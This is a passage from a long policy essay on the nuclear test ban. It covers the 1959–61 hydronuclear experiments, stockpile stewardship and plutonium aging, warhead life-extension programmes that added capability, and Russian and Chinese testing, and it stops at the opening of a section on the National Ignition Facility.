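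In June 1959 two of the designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, warned that several weapons already in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might fail this test. According to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a history published by Los Alamos, four types of weapon that had entered service in 1958 were now in doubt, and the military tightened its handling rules and halted some production. The computers of the time could not settle the question, and the moratorium ruled out the obvious way to do so, a nuclear test.

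In August the laboratory proposed a way around this. It would detonate a weapon's conventional explosive around far less plutonium or uranium than a nuclear explosion needed, and increase the amount in small steps from one experiment to the next. It would stop once it had detected a chain reaction and could estimate how the real weapon would behave. These became known as hydronuclear experiments.

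The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, was uneasy about asking his staff to do this on his own authority. He told officials in Washington that his staff had to be confident that the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy" and that the president understood what it involved. President Eisenhower approved the work in September. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, John McCone, later assured him that the nuclear energy released in any experiment would not exceed the energy of one pound of high explosive.

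In preparation, Eisenhower announced publicly on 29 December 1959 that the United States would continue weapon research and "laboratory-type experiments" during the suspension. He did not mention the planned series. Two days later Bradbury received word that the president had approved the series and that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

The first of these safety experiments was held at a remote spot on the Los Alamos site on 12 January 1960, and eight more followed within a month. The team buried the devices 50 to 100 feet down. By April it had answered the most urgent safety questions, and no experiment had released more energy than about a thousandth of a pound (half a gram) of TNT. Los Alamos did 35 experiments in all, and the Livermore laboratory did 11 in Nevada. The largest release in a safety experiment was equivalent to about a hundredth of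 a pound of TNT. A separate experiment in June 1961, on an older kind of design, reached four-tenths of a pound.

(The published accounts disagree on some of these numbers. The National Research Council gives a hundredth of a pound as the overall maximum, apparently leaving out the June 1961 experiment. A 2002 report by the National Academy of Sciences put Eisenhower's limit at four pounds. Thorn and Westervelt, who quote the correspondence, give one pound, and so does the 2012 study.)

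Officials could reconcile these experiments with the moratorium because it was a voluntary suspension with no text defining a test, and nobody had discussed very small experiments when it began. The expected nuclear energy release was also less than the energy of the chemical explosive in the device. Thorn and Westervelt propose a similar definition, under which a nuclear explosion has to release at least as much energy per gram as high explosive does. Even Herbert Scoville, a well-informed opponent of nuclear testing, later accepted that these had not been bomb tests, "because there was no nuclear yield". Some of the experiments did release a little nuclear energy, so his reason was wrong, but his conclusion was close to the official one.

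That conclusion was reasonable for 1959, but the government reached it alone and in secret, with an announcement ready in case word got out. Hardly anyone outside Los Alamos noticed the experiments until 1976, when Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, mentioned them in a memoir. The Soviet Union ran similar experiments. Russian accounts cited by the National Research Council describe about 40 "non-explosive chain reaction" experiments in 1958, 1960, 1961 and 1963, with an upper limit equivalent to one kilogram of TNT, to study how plutonium and uranium respond to extreme pressure. So in 1960 both sides were observing a halt while privately exempting much the same kind of work from it.

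Later officials set different limits. President Carter's administration planned to allow experiments with yields of up to 100 pounds under a test ban, 100 times Eisenhower's limit. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, classed anything below one ton as a laboratory experiment and left it out of the official list of Soviet tests. The upper limit for a hydronuclear test is about two kilograms in American usage and 100 kilograms in Russian usage. Russia's habit of not counting such experiments as tests is one reason for American suspicions today.

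Under the present American standard, any of the 1960–61 experiments that went supercritical would be forbidden. Most would now count as subcritical experiments, because only a few reached criticality. The team raised the amount of material step by step in a single programme with the same equipment, and at some point it crossed what is now the legal limit.

The experiments made weapons safer by confirming the fault in one important weapon and pointing to a safer version. In 1966 a B-52 bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Palomares in Spain. The impact set off conventional explosive in the bombs, which scattered plutonium but caused no nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely if the bombs had not been modified.

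That repair was partly lucky, because Los Alamos had already tested the safer version at full power before the moratorium. The team could specify a safe design for another weapon but could not tell how well it would perform, so that weapon had to wait until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed. Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble when it stops testing. They were writing at a weapon laboratory while the United States was still testing. The trouble they describe came from weapons that had entered service just before a halt, with their safety barely understood, so it is weaker evidence about a stockpile of older, thoroughly tested designs.

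### What a country could learn by crossing the line

Whether a small violation matters depends on what the country that committed it would learn. *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, which the National Academy of Sciences published in 2002, compares countries with little experience of testing and design with those that have a lot. The table below simplifies its findings about what tests of each size could plausibly achieve.

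| Yield (TNT equivalent) | Less experienced country | More experienced country |
|---|---|---|
| Subcritical only | Data on materials; simple, bulky fission weapons | The same, plus limited insight into boosted weapons |
| Under 100 kg | One-point safety tests, with difficulty | One-point safety tests; an unboosted weapon of about 10 tons |
| 100 kg to 10 tons | One-point safety tests | An unboosted weapon of about 100 tons |
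| 10 tons to 1–2 kilotons | Somewhat lighter and more efficient fission weapons; with difficulty, proof of a compact weapon of up to 1–2 kilotons | Proof of a compact weapon of up to 1–2 kilotons; partial development of primaries |
| 1–2 to 20 kilotons | Low-yield boosted weapons; eventually some primaries and low-yield thermonuclear weapons | The same, more readily |
| Over 20 kilotons | Eventually, full boosted and thermonuclear weapons | New types of boosted and thermonuclear weapons |

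The first row is perhaps the most surprising, because it means a country could develop a crude bomb without any nuclear test, as the United States did with the one it dropped on Hiroshima. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries from doing this, but a test ban alone does not prevent it. The ban does more to keep a country from moving on to lighter and more powerful weapons.

A country new to nuclear weapons would gain almost nothing from tests that only just break the ban. Such tests mainly show whether a weapon is safe in an accident, which may not be its first concern, and they use up scarce plutonium or uranium. An experienced country could use them for more, including developing a very small battlefield weapon. But it would need far larger explosions to fully develop a new primary, and those are much harder to hide.

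The National Research Council's committee was more dismissive in 2012. It could not identify a significant advantage for any country in testing below one ton, although it allowed that Russia, with its long history of such experiments, might find them somewhat useful for maintaining or modernising its weapons. The two assessments are somewhat at odds, since a new 10-ton weapon is presumably worth something to a country that wants one. The later committee was mainly asking whether a violation would endanger the United States or force it to test again, and it thought Russia could field low-yield weapons based on past designs anyway.

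The United States seems to have very little to gain from hydronuclear tests, which are forbidden. The committee thought repeated hydronuclear tests might reveal signs of aging in plutonium parts, but that X-ray facilities and experiments just below criticality could provide the same information legally. The leaders of the weapon laboratories told the committee that even if they were allowed to carry out hydronuclear tests, they would rather spend the money on computer models and the experiments they already had.

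## How are warheads kept working without test explosions?

American laboratories maintain warheads through stockpile stewardship, a programme that relies on inspection, experiments and computing instead of test explosions. It began with two directives that President Clinton signed in 1993. According to the Congressional Research Service, in the first he reportedly extended the testing moratorium and told the Department of Energy to preserve the ability to resume testing. The second set the policy for maintaining the weapons during the moratorium.

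The programme was also a political bargain. Clinton made strong funding for it a condition of accepting a zero-yield test ban. The laboratories could expect money and new machines, and senators got an assurance that the arsenal would keep working without tests. The Senate still rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999.

### The yearly cycle

The work starts at the Pantex plant in Texas, where technicians dismantle warheads sampled from the stockpile and look for problems. Plutonium is one possible source, and NNSA has also listed aging explosives and other organic materials, corroded uranium, and defects.

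Some parts run down on a known schedule. Boosting uses tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Half of any supply decays in about 12 years, so crews must keep replacing the containers that hold it. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, makes new tritium in two of its reactors in 18-month runs, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

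Engineers then test components to see whether they would survive storage, flight and the radiation from other nuclear explosions. Sandia uses a small research reactor for some of these tests. Hydrodynamic and subcritical experiments show how the primary implodes. Large lasers and electrical machines briefly recreate some of the heat and pressure of a nuclear explosion.

The results go into computer models that calculate how any wear or flaws inspectors found would affect the warhead's performance. Designers check the models against records of past nuclear tests. If a problem looks serious, they can replace the part or refurbish the whole warhead.

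Every year, the directors of the three laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command, the military command for nuclear forces, each assess the weapons. Their assessments go to the president and Congress through the secretaries of energy and defense. An urgent problem that might require a nuclear test would be reported sooner.

### Margin and uncertainty

Designers use all this evidence to judge a weapon by comparing its margin with their uncertainty about that margin. The margin is the amount by which a part exceeds the minimum it needs to work, and the uncertainty is how far off their estimate of it might be.

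Suppose a part has to deliver 100 units of something and the models predict 130, give or take 15. The margin is 30 and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. Some years later, aging has cut the prediction to 120, but better experiments have reduced the uncertainty to 8. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Case | Needed | Delivered | Margin | Uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New part | 100 | 130 | 30 | 15 | 2.0 |
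| Aged part, better measured | 100 | 120 | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Aged part, uncertainty underestimated | 100 | 120 | 20 | 25 | 0.8 |

The ratio has gone up even though the part has become weaker. The basic case for stewardship is that experiments can raise confidence in a weapon even while it deteriorates. But the low end of the estimates has fallen slightly, from 115 units delivered by the new part to 112 by the aged one.

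The last row shows the method's weak point. The uncertainty is itself an estimate, and it leaves out any effect that nobody has thought of. If the true uncertainty were 25, the part might fail, and the official ratio of 2.5 would not show the problem.

The same arithmetic determines how long a part can stay in service. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) defines the lifetime of a pit, the plutonium core of a primary, as the point at which aging causes an unacceptable loss of margin. Suppose the aged part in the example loses another 0.2 units of margin a year and designers want the ratio of margin to uncertainty to stay above 1. They can keep the part for 60 years if the uncertainty is 8, but only 25 if it is 15. The metal is the same in both cases, so a part's lifetime depends in good part on how much scientists know. Lifetimes also differ between weapons because some designs have more margin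 to lose.

### What happens to old plutonium

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so only about one nucleus in 700 decays in 50 years. Each decay knocks surrounding atoms out of place and leaves a helium atom in the metal. Some of the displaced atoms settle back into place, a process called annealing. The remaining damage matters for a warhead if it changes how the metal behaves when explosives compress it.

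Scientists speed up aging by mixing faster-decaying types of plutonium into their samples. According to GAO's *Plutonium Pit Aging* (2024), these samples can approximate the effects of 150 years or more of aging. The substitute is imperfect because damage builds up faster than in a real pit, while the annealing that repairs some of it may not keep pace.

The first big result came in 2006, when the laboratories estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years, according to an announcement that Arms Control Wonk (2006) reproduced. JASON reviewed their work the same year, including how they had used data from old nuclear tests, and concluded that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years.

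JASON's short letter of November 2019, which NNSA (2020) passed on to Congress, was less reassuring. Experiments had by then found changes in both naturally and artificially aged plutonium. JASON saw no impending problem, but warned that the computer models might not be valid for old pits, and complained that the laboratories had not given aging research enough priority over the past decade. The letter did not update the first estimate of pit lifetimes, made thirteen years earlier. An NNSA official later confirmed that the reason was a lack of data, according to Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.'s Nuclear Arsenal*.

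NNSA responded in 2021 with a ten-year research plan, which GAO estimated would cost about $1 billion. JASON reviewed the first half of the research in March 2026 and found that plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly". The changes in its properties are too small to cast doubt on the weapons' current performance. Updated estimates for each type of weapon are due by fiscal year 2030.

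This is good evidence about today's warheads but weaker evidence about those of 2060. Most pits are at least 30 years old. According to the 2019 letter, some would reach 80 before the United States could replace them, even if everything went well. That age is still within both estimates from 2006, but those estimates predate the changes researchers have seen since 2010, and the published summary of the 2026 study gives no new figure.

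How fast pits age affects the case for building new ones. NNSA is working towards making 80 a year, and its budget includes a provisional $25 billion for one of the two factories. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*, notes that the agency partly justified this plan with a 2019 letter in which JASON urged it to restart production "expeditiously". The 2026 summary is milder, describing production as something that "may be needed". Dylan Spaulding, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the plan, says in *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) that the study shows aging poses no risk to the existing stockpile. That goes a bit further than JASON, whose finding was about present performance and which still wanted the factories as insurance.

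### The directors and the doubters

The laboratory directors have concluded year after year that the United States does not need to test. The head of NNSA said in August 2024 that there were "no technical reasons" for testing. Brandon Williams, whom President Trump later nominated for the same job, told senators at his hearing that he "would not advise testing" above the criticality threshold (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Order to 'Start' Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*).

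The directors have a stake in the answer, since stewardship funds much of their laboratories' work. But the laboratories would also run any new tests, so it isn't obvious which answer would benefit them more. A director who vouched for a warhead despite private doubts would also be taking an enormous risk.

Trump took the opposite view in an interview that McKenzie quotes, saying that a country with nuclear weapons has to test them to be sure how they will perform. Technical sceptics worry more specifically about refurbishment. Each round replaces some original parts, often with new materials, because the old ones are no longer made or are too dangerous to make. No single change matters much, but after several rounds a warhead may differ significantly from the design that exploded successfully in Nevada. Scientists could then be using their models to predict the performance of a weapon that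 nobody has tested.

NNSA asked JASON to study this question, according to JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009). JASON found "no evidence" that the accumulated changes had increased the risk to certification, the formal judgement that a warhead will work. Physics Today's *JASON advisers say nuclear arsenal is good to go for decades* (2009) reports that JASON thought the laboratories could extend warhead lifetimes for decades "with no anticipated loss in confidence". The finding was awkward for NNSA. Kristensen and Oelrich's *JASON and Replacement Warheads* (2009) points out that NNSA, the laboratories and the defense secretary had all been arguing for replacement warheads.

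JASON's 2009 study remains the best answer to the drift argument, but it is 17 years old and covered only the warheads deployed at the time. JASON has since taken drift seriously as a future risk. In a 2019 letter, it suggested ways to restore the margin lost to aging. One was to change the gas used for boosting, which the laboratories had already done or were doing. Another was to modify the high explosive, but JASON advised care because such changes might make the warheads differ more from those tested, and certification depends on those tests. A repair can therefore increase both the predicted margin and the uncertainty.

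A nuclear test would show only that one warhead worked on one day, which is less than Trump suggests. To learn how age affects a type of weapon, scientists would need either many explosions or the laboratory work they already do. Tests would be more useful for checking a model against a heavily modified design, and some analysts worry that new warheads will lead to demands for tests.

### The cost, and the state of the machines

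Stewardship was meant to replace testing, and it has been expensive. Congress gave NNSA $20.4 billion for weapons work in fiscal year 2026, plus $3.9 billion from a separate law. For 2027 the agency asked for $27.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Officials describe this as a 35 percent increase, but it is about 13 percent if the 2026 total includes the separate money. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $22.1 billion in May 2026.

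Only about a sixth of the request, $4.6 billion, is for the research branch that runs the experiments and models, and assesses the weapons. Another $8.8 billion would go to modernising the factories and equipment that make materials and parts, so the total is a poor measure of what it costs just to keep old warheads reliable.

The research facilities are getting old. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) describes an internal plan from 2024 that lists 46 investments over 20 years, 35 of them in new buildings. Two of the most important machines, the laser at Livermore and Sandia's Z machine, are nearly 20 and 30 years old and need refurbishment to reduce the risk of catastrophic failure. Sandia's research reactor is close to the end of its life. A replacement would cost $2 billion to $3.9 billion and not be ready until 2038.

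The new equipment for subcritical experiments is also late. Scorpius, the X-ray machine, is now expected to cost more than $2.2 billion and to be finished in fiscal year 2033, three years later than NNSA planned in 2023. The new plutonium lifetime estimates are due in 2030, so scientists will have to make them without it. JASON wants the first experiments with the new equipment by 2030 if possible and by 2035 at the latest.

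NNSA is much less sure how much it needs to spend on people. When it asked its sites, they requested an extra $1.2 billion a year for scientific staff, which was more than the agency had expected to spend on the entire plan. Officials considered the figures unreliable and left them out. The agency has promised GAO a proper analysis by December 2027.

### Staying ready to test

Subcritical experiments help the United States avoid nuclear tests, but they also maintain its ability to resume them, because staff use the tunnels to practice much of what a full test would require. NNSA has had no separate budget for test readiness since fiscal year 2010 and pays for it through stewardship. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) noted that the 2027 budget request contained no line for nuclear testing, even after Trump's October 2025 announcement about it. A foreign government therefore can't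 tell from the budget how much of the work is maintenance and how much is preparation for testing.

The goal of being ready to test within 24 to 36 months dates from Clinton's 1993 directive. Under a 2022 Biden administration memorandum, the longer deadline means that the United States should be able to explode a warhead from the existing stockpile, with limited instruments, within 36 months of an order, assuming it can overcome the legal obstacles. Such a test would show whether the warhead worked but would teach scientists relatively little. A fully instrumented test could take longer to prepare.

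Safety and environmental rules would probably delay a new test more than the engineering would, according to a 2012 National Academies study cited by the Congressional Research Service. The president could waive these rules by declaring a national emergency. Paul Dickman, a retired official of Argonne National Laboratory, is more doubtful about the engineering and says the government has lost expertise it would need. He has a point, because the last test was in 1992 and people who worked on it as young engineers are now approaching retirement. Subcritical experiments pass on some of their skills, but engineers can practise containing a large underground nuclear explosion only in a real test.

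### What Russia and China do

Much less is publicly known about how Russia and China maintain their warheads. American officials say China is expanding its capacity to research, develop, test and produce warheads to support a growing arsenal.

Russia and China have less test data than the United States, which carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, compared with 715 by the Soviet Union and 45 by China. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in November 2025 that the United States also has much better computing tools, and that if it resumed testing, Russia and China would do the same and catch up. His argument seems strongest for China, whose designers have so few past tests to check their models against.

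## Has maintenance work produced new weapons?

The United States has not put a new nuclear design into service since it stopped testing in 1992, but several of its old warheads have gained new abilities since then. Most of the changes came through life extension programmes, in which engineers refurbish or replace a warhead's parts so that it can serve for decades longer. According to the amendment history at GovInfo, the definition of these programmes in American law until 2009 allowed engineers to replace non-nuclear parts and even modify nuclear ones, provided that the aim was to preserve the weapon's abilities.

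### Four meanings of "new"

People who argue about new warheads often mean different things by "new". A warhead may have a nuclear design that differs from any its makers have exploded. It may have new parts around an old nuclear design. It may have a new military use, because it can destroy targets the old version could not, or because a president might fire it where the old version seemed too destructive. Or it may be an old warhead on a new missile or aircraft.

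Congress uses a narrower test, set out in FindLaw's *Requirements for specific request for new or modified nuclear weapons*. A weapon is new if it contains a pit or a canned subassembly (the sealed unit that holds the secondary) that was neither in the stockpile nor in production on 2 December 2002. It is modified if engineers change one of those two components to meet a military requirement that the weapon did not originally have. Under a literal reading, a weapon that gets a new fuze or guidance kit is neither new nor modified, however much more useful it becomes.

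The table applies the four meanings to seven American weapons. The yields of the W76-2 and the two bombs are unofficial estimates.

| Weapon | Yield (kilotons) | Nuclear design | Other parts | Military use | Delivery system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W76-1 | About 100 | Old | New, including the fuze | New: missile silos | Same submarine missile |
| W76-2 | Perhaps 5–8 | Old, altered to lower the yield | Mostly as in the W76-1 | New: limited strikes | Same submarine missile |
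| B61-12 | Up to about 50 | Old | New, including a guided tail | Old targets, with less yield | Adds the F-35A fighter |
| B61-13 | Up to about 360 | Old | As in the B61-12 | Better against hard targets | Same bomber |
| Reliable Replacement Warhead (cancelled) | Not public | New | New | None intended | Existing missiles |
| W87-1 | Not public | Modified version of an old one | New | None intended | New land-based missile |
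| W93 | Not public | Secret, but meant to need no test | New | Officially, adds to existing forces | New submarines and re-entry body |

### Accuracy in place of yield

A weapon can become far more capable while its nuclear part stays the same. A missile silo is a hard target, which means that it survives unless a warhead explodes very close to it. The distance at which the blast is still strong enough grows only with the cube root of the yield, so the area within which a hit will do grows with the yield to the power of two-thirds. The area over which warheads scatter grows with the square of their typical miss distance. Dividing one by the other gives a rough measure of a warhead's effect on a hard target:

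effect ∝ yield^(2/3) ÷ (miss distance)²

Halving the miss distance therefore multiplies the effect by four. Achieving the same improvement through yield alone would require a warhead eight times as powerful, because 8^(2/3) is 4.

The B61 bombs show the trade between yield and accuracy. The older B61-7 has a maximum yield of about 360 kilotons and the B61-12 about 50. That difference alone would cut the B61-12's effect on a hard target to 27 percent of the B61-7's. But the B61-12 has a steerable tail, and reducing the miss distance to a little over half the B61-7's would make up the whole loss. Outside estimates suggest that the tail reduces it further. The B61-13 combines the B61-12's accuracy with roughly the B61-7's yield. If the tail halves the miss distance, the B61-13 has four times the B61-7's effect on a hard target.

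This measure is not a probability, and it is of little use for targets such as cities or airfields, which a large warhead can destroy even if it lands some distance away. If the lethal distance equals the miss distance within which half of warheads land, the chance of destroying the target is 50 percent. Quadrupling the effect raises that chance to about 94 percent, and further improvements add very little.

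### The W76 fuze

The W76 is the most numerous warhead in the American arsenal and arms the Navy's Trident missiles. Its life extension programme gave it a new fuze, the device that controls when the warhead explodes. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017) argued in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* that the new fuze had roughly tripled the "killing power" of American ballistic missiles.

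The old fuze set off the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead overshooting a silo could pass close enough above to destroy it but explode too far beyond. The new fuze can compensate for an overshoot without making the missile more accurate. It measures its altitude 60 to 80 kilometres up, before the air has slowed the warhead much. If the warhead is higher than planned, it is going to overshoot, so the fuze sets it off earlier, above the silo. Planners also aim slightly beyond the target so that more of the errors are overshoots.

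Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about half of the warheads with the old fuze would have destroyed a very hard Russian silo, compared with 86 percent with the new one. The factor of three is the number of old warheads needed to match one new one, since three aimed at the same silo would have had a combined 87.5 percent chance of destroying it (1 − 0.5³). By the rough formula above, the improvement is equivalent to raising the yield from 100 kilotons to about 480. That is close to the yield of the W88, the much larger warhead that had previously been the Navy's weapon against silos.

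The change matters more in an attack on all of Russia's silos. Russia had 136 silo-based missiles at the time. Two old warheads per silo would have left about 34 missiles intact, while two new ones would have left about three and used 272 of the 506 W76-1 warheads then deployed. The article says this is what one would expect from a country planning to disarm its enemies in a surprise attack, and warns that Russia might respond by giving junior commanders authority to launch.

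A commentary in Defense One (2022) rejected this kind of alarm, describing the changes as modest upgrades to wires, sensors, batteries and computing gear that made the arsenal safer and more reliable. The upgrades did not increase any weapon's yield, make it easier to launch, or give the Pentagon a whole new list of targets.

All of that may be true, but most of it doesn't address the claim, because Kristensen and colleagues never suggested that the yield had increased. The point about targets is better, because the W88 and land-based missiles could already destroy silos, as they concede. But they estimate that the share of the Navy's submarine warheads able to destroy hard targets rose from about a fifth to all of them in the decade to 2017.

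The improvement was intended, not a side effect of replacing old parts. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Energy Department's 1997 stewardship plan said the new fuze was meant to enable the W76 "to take advantage of" the Trident missile's higher accuracy. The admiral in charge of the programme said publicly that year that changing the fuze would bring a significant improvement. Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities* (2017) noted that NNSA's 2017 press release announcing that it had finished making the component did not mention the improvement.

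The numbers are uncertain because they depend on assumptions about the strength of Russian silos and on every missile working. If one warhead in ten failed, about seven silos would survive instead of three, and some Russian missiles carry many warheads each. Mobile missiles and submarines at sea would be harder to find than silos. The inference about American intentions is even weaker, and the article itself says that no competent president would order such an attack. But Russian planners have to judge what the weapons can do. John Harvey, a former Pentagon and NNSA official, acknowledged to the Center for Public Integrity that it was hard to know whether such capabilities might push an adversary to launch hastily on a false alarm.

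### From new designs to a pledge against them

American policy on new warheads has changed with almost every administration. In the 1990s, engineers put an existing B61 into a strengthened case so that it could attack buried targets. This version, the B61-11, entered service in 1997. The George W. Bush administration wanted a better weapon of this kind, the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator. According to the Arms Control Association's *Obama's NPR*, Congress eventually rejected it as unnecessary and provocative.

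The same administration proposed the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design with generous margins, to replace existing warheads. Los Alamos and Livermore submitted competing versions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the council of officials that oversees nuclear weapons said the warhead would not need underground testing and could allow a smaller stockpile, because the country would rely less on spares. Livermore's version won in 2007, but Congress withheld the money to develop it, and President Obama ended the programme in 2009.

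His administration then promised, in its 2010 nuclear policy review, that the United States would not develop new nuclear warheads. Refurbished warheads could use only nuclear parts based on designs that had already worked in tests, and refurbishment could not give them new missions or "new military capabilities". The administration strongly preferred refurbishing a warhead, or reusing nuclear components from another one, to building replacements.

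The W76-1 was already hard to reconcile with this pledge. The Navy had received the first one in February 2009, and deliveries continued throughout Obama's presidency. Officials could keep to the letter of the pledge by reading "new military capabilities" as things that no American weapon could do before. The W88 could already destroy silos, so a W76 that could do so added nothing new by that standard, though the capability was plainly new for the W76 itself.

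Congress stopped a warhead that had a new nuclear design but was meant for existing missions, while a fuze that greatly increased the threat to Russian silos went into service with little debate. A rule about nuclear designs is easier to state and enforce than a rule about capabilities, but it restricts the wrong things if the worry is a surprise attack.

### What became of the pledge

The first Trump administration abandoned the 2010 approach in its 2018 review, which called for a low-yield version of "a small number of existing SLBM warheads" (submarine-launched ballistic missile warheads). This became the W76-2. A year before the review, General John Hyten, who commanded American nuclear forces, had told reporters he was comfortable with the existing range of options, according to The Cipher Brief.

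The W76-2 shows how quickly a government can field a weapon that is new in use but old in design. Production began in February 2019, about a year after the review, and the Pentagon announced its deployment in February 2020, The Washington Times (2020) reported. Engineers probably lowered the yield by keeping the secondary from contributing to the explosion. The W76-2 is much worse than the W76-1 at destroying silos, so the formula for hard targets doesn't capture its purpose at all. An essay in War on the Rocks defends it as the proportionate response to limited Russian nuclear use that the United States had lacked. Opponents fear that a less destructive weapon would tempt commanders to use it in a crisis.

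The Biden administration kept the W76-2 and in 2023 announced that it would add the B61-13. According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the first B61-13 was completed in May 2025, deliveries to the Air Force have begun, and the bomb will replace some of the B61-7s. Work on the B61-12 has moved from production to routine upkeep. Fighters, including those of some NATO allies, can carry the B61-12, while the B-2 bomber is the only aircraft listed for the B61-13.

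Two other programmes put warheads from the old W80 family on new missiles. The W80-4 is for an air-launched cruise missile and should enter production by September 2027. The W80-5 is for a sea-launched one and is scheduled for limited deployment by September 2032. NNSA chose to draw heavily on weapons already in service for the W80-5, because a design close to a proven one needs less testing and analysis.

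The W87-1 and W93 come closer to being new warheads. The W87-1 will replace the W78 on the Sentinel, a future land-based missile, with the first unit due in fiscal year 2033. Its nuclear design is modified from that of the existing W87-0. Los Alamos will make new pits for it, although some warheads may use recycled ones, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, which opposes the laboratory's weapons work. The group calls the W87-1 a new warhead, while NNSA calls it a modification.

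NNSA's phase numbering suggests that the W93 is a new weapon. The agency numbers the development stages of a new weapon from 1 to 6, and those of a change to an existing weapon from 6.1 to 6.6. The W87-1 is in phase 6.3, while the W93 was due to enter phase 3 at the start of fiscal year 2027. Its first unit is planned for 2035. The Washington Times (2024) called the W93 the first new American warhead in 40 years. The energy secretary and the head of NNSA told Congress in 2024 that the country would build it without nuclear testing. That plan is credible only if the warhead's nuclear parts stay close to designs that worked in past tests.

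Hardly anything remains of the 2010 policy. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Energy Department's budget request describes the modernisation work as providing "new warhead capabilities", and that the head of NNSA has testified that he wants a "more diverse, flexible, and effective deterrent". The request also includes $100 million for future weapons. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, finds hints of three designs in it, including an air-delivered weapon probably meant for attacking bunkers. These are early studies, and most such studies never lead to weapons.

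### Where designers would need to test

The National Research Council's 2012 study found that the established nuclear powers can probably modify their warheads without testing as long as they stay within the range of designs they have already tested. It concluded that Russia and China were unlikely to be able to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside that range without "several multi-kiloton tests" to build confidence in them. American intelligence and a completed monitoring network would probably detect such tests, even if either country tried to hide them.

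The Arms Control Association quotes this finding as if it covered all five recognised nuclear powers, but the original names only Russia and China. According to another part of the study, turning the advanced concepts that American laboratories explored during the testing years into weapons would have taken several multi-kiloton tests, and probably still would. It is therefore fair to extend the finding at least to the United States.

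The finding is about confidence, and a government could deploy a weapon it was less sure of. The study also did not cover countries that might steal a tested design or get one from an ally, and it predates 14 years of improvements in computing. Nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly where the tested range ends. The range must be much wider for the United States than for China, which tested far less, so the same ban leaves American designers far more room.

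France planned ahead for replacing its warheads without new tests. According to its 2008 defence white paper, quoted in the study, France could not guarantee identical copies of its old warheads without testing them. French designers therefore based the replacements on a "robust warhead" concept, which they had checked in the final test series of 1995, despite the anger those tests provoked.

### New warheads in Russia and China

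Russia has built new delivery systems, including a nuclear-powered torpedo that it was testing by 2016. There is much less evidence about the warheads.

*Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider 2026) collects claims that Russia has fielded the kind of low-yield weapons that the National Research Council thought Russia could build without testing. Schneider, a former Pentagon official who supports renewed testing, cites an analyst's 2017 statement that Russia had given about half of its 5,000 tactical weapons new warheads with yields below a kiloton. That total is more than twice the usual public estimates, which casts some doubt on the rest of the statement. Schneider also quotes Viktor Mikhailov, the former Russian atomic energy minister, on a small warhead in a hardened case that would burrow 30 to 40 metres into rock. Mikhailov's remarks show that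 Russian designers wanted such a weapon, but the published quotations do not establish that Russia built it.

China has the least test experience of the three and is changing its forces the most. In 2012 each of its nuclear missiles was thought to carry one warhead. It has since deployed missiles that carry several, which need smaller warheads. Its last tests before 1996 probably helped it develop a smaller warhead. American officials quoted by CNN believe that China wants still smaller warheads for such missiles, as well as low-yield weapons of a kind it has never had. They link this to a secret nuclear test that they say China carried out in June 2020.

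Even if that test took place, its size would limit what China learned. The United States estimates the yield at about ten tons of TNT, or more if China muffled the explosion. According to the 2012 study, cited in a Hoover Institution analysis, tests of 1 to 100 tons could help an experienced country check its computer models and develop low-yield weapons, but not deploy strategic weapons outside its tested range. Schneider replies that American officials also accuse China of preparing for tests of hundreds of tons, which could help it prove a new primary. His objection is reasonable, but nobody has shown that China carried out tests of that size.

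### What the ban froze

The test ban and the moratoria before it have largely limited each country's reliable strategic warheads to the kinds it had tested by the mid-1990s. The treaty's preamble credits the ban with "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons", but the ban has constrained improvement less than this suggests.

The number of weapons the ban prevented is harder to estimate. According to the National Research Council, the United States left its advanced concepts undeveloped mainly because the armed forces never set a requirement for them. Congress stopped both the earth penetrator and the Reliable Replacement Warhead, and neither decision depended on whether the weapon needed a test.

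The improvements were mostly in parts that engineers can still test in full. The Navy planned five missile flights between 2001 and 2008 to test the W76 fuze. It could fly the fuze on a real missile, measure when it triggered, correct any faults and fly it again. A nuclear test ban doesn't restrict missile flights, so the fuze's designers could work much as they would have before 1992.

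## Is the National Ignition Facility for energy or for weapons?

A test ban lets engineers fly a new fuze on a real missile, but not set off the warhead. They come closest to reproducing the conditions in the warhead's hottest stage at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a stadium-sized laser at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. NNSA pays for NIF and mostly uses it to study weapons, although news reports usually present it as a step towards clean energy. Governments generally accept that laser fusion is legal, even though NIF's record shot released slightly more nuclear energy than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT, the limit the United States once wanted to allow in hydronuclear tests.

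### How a shot works

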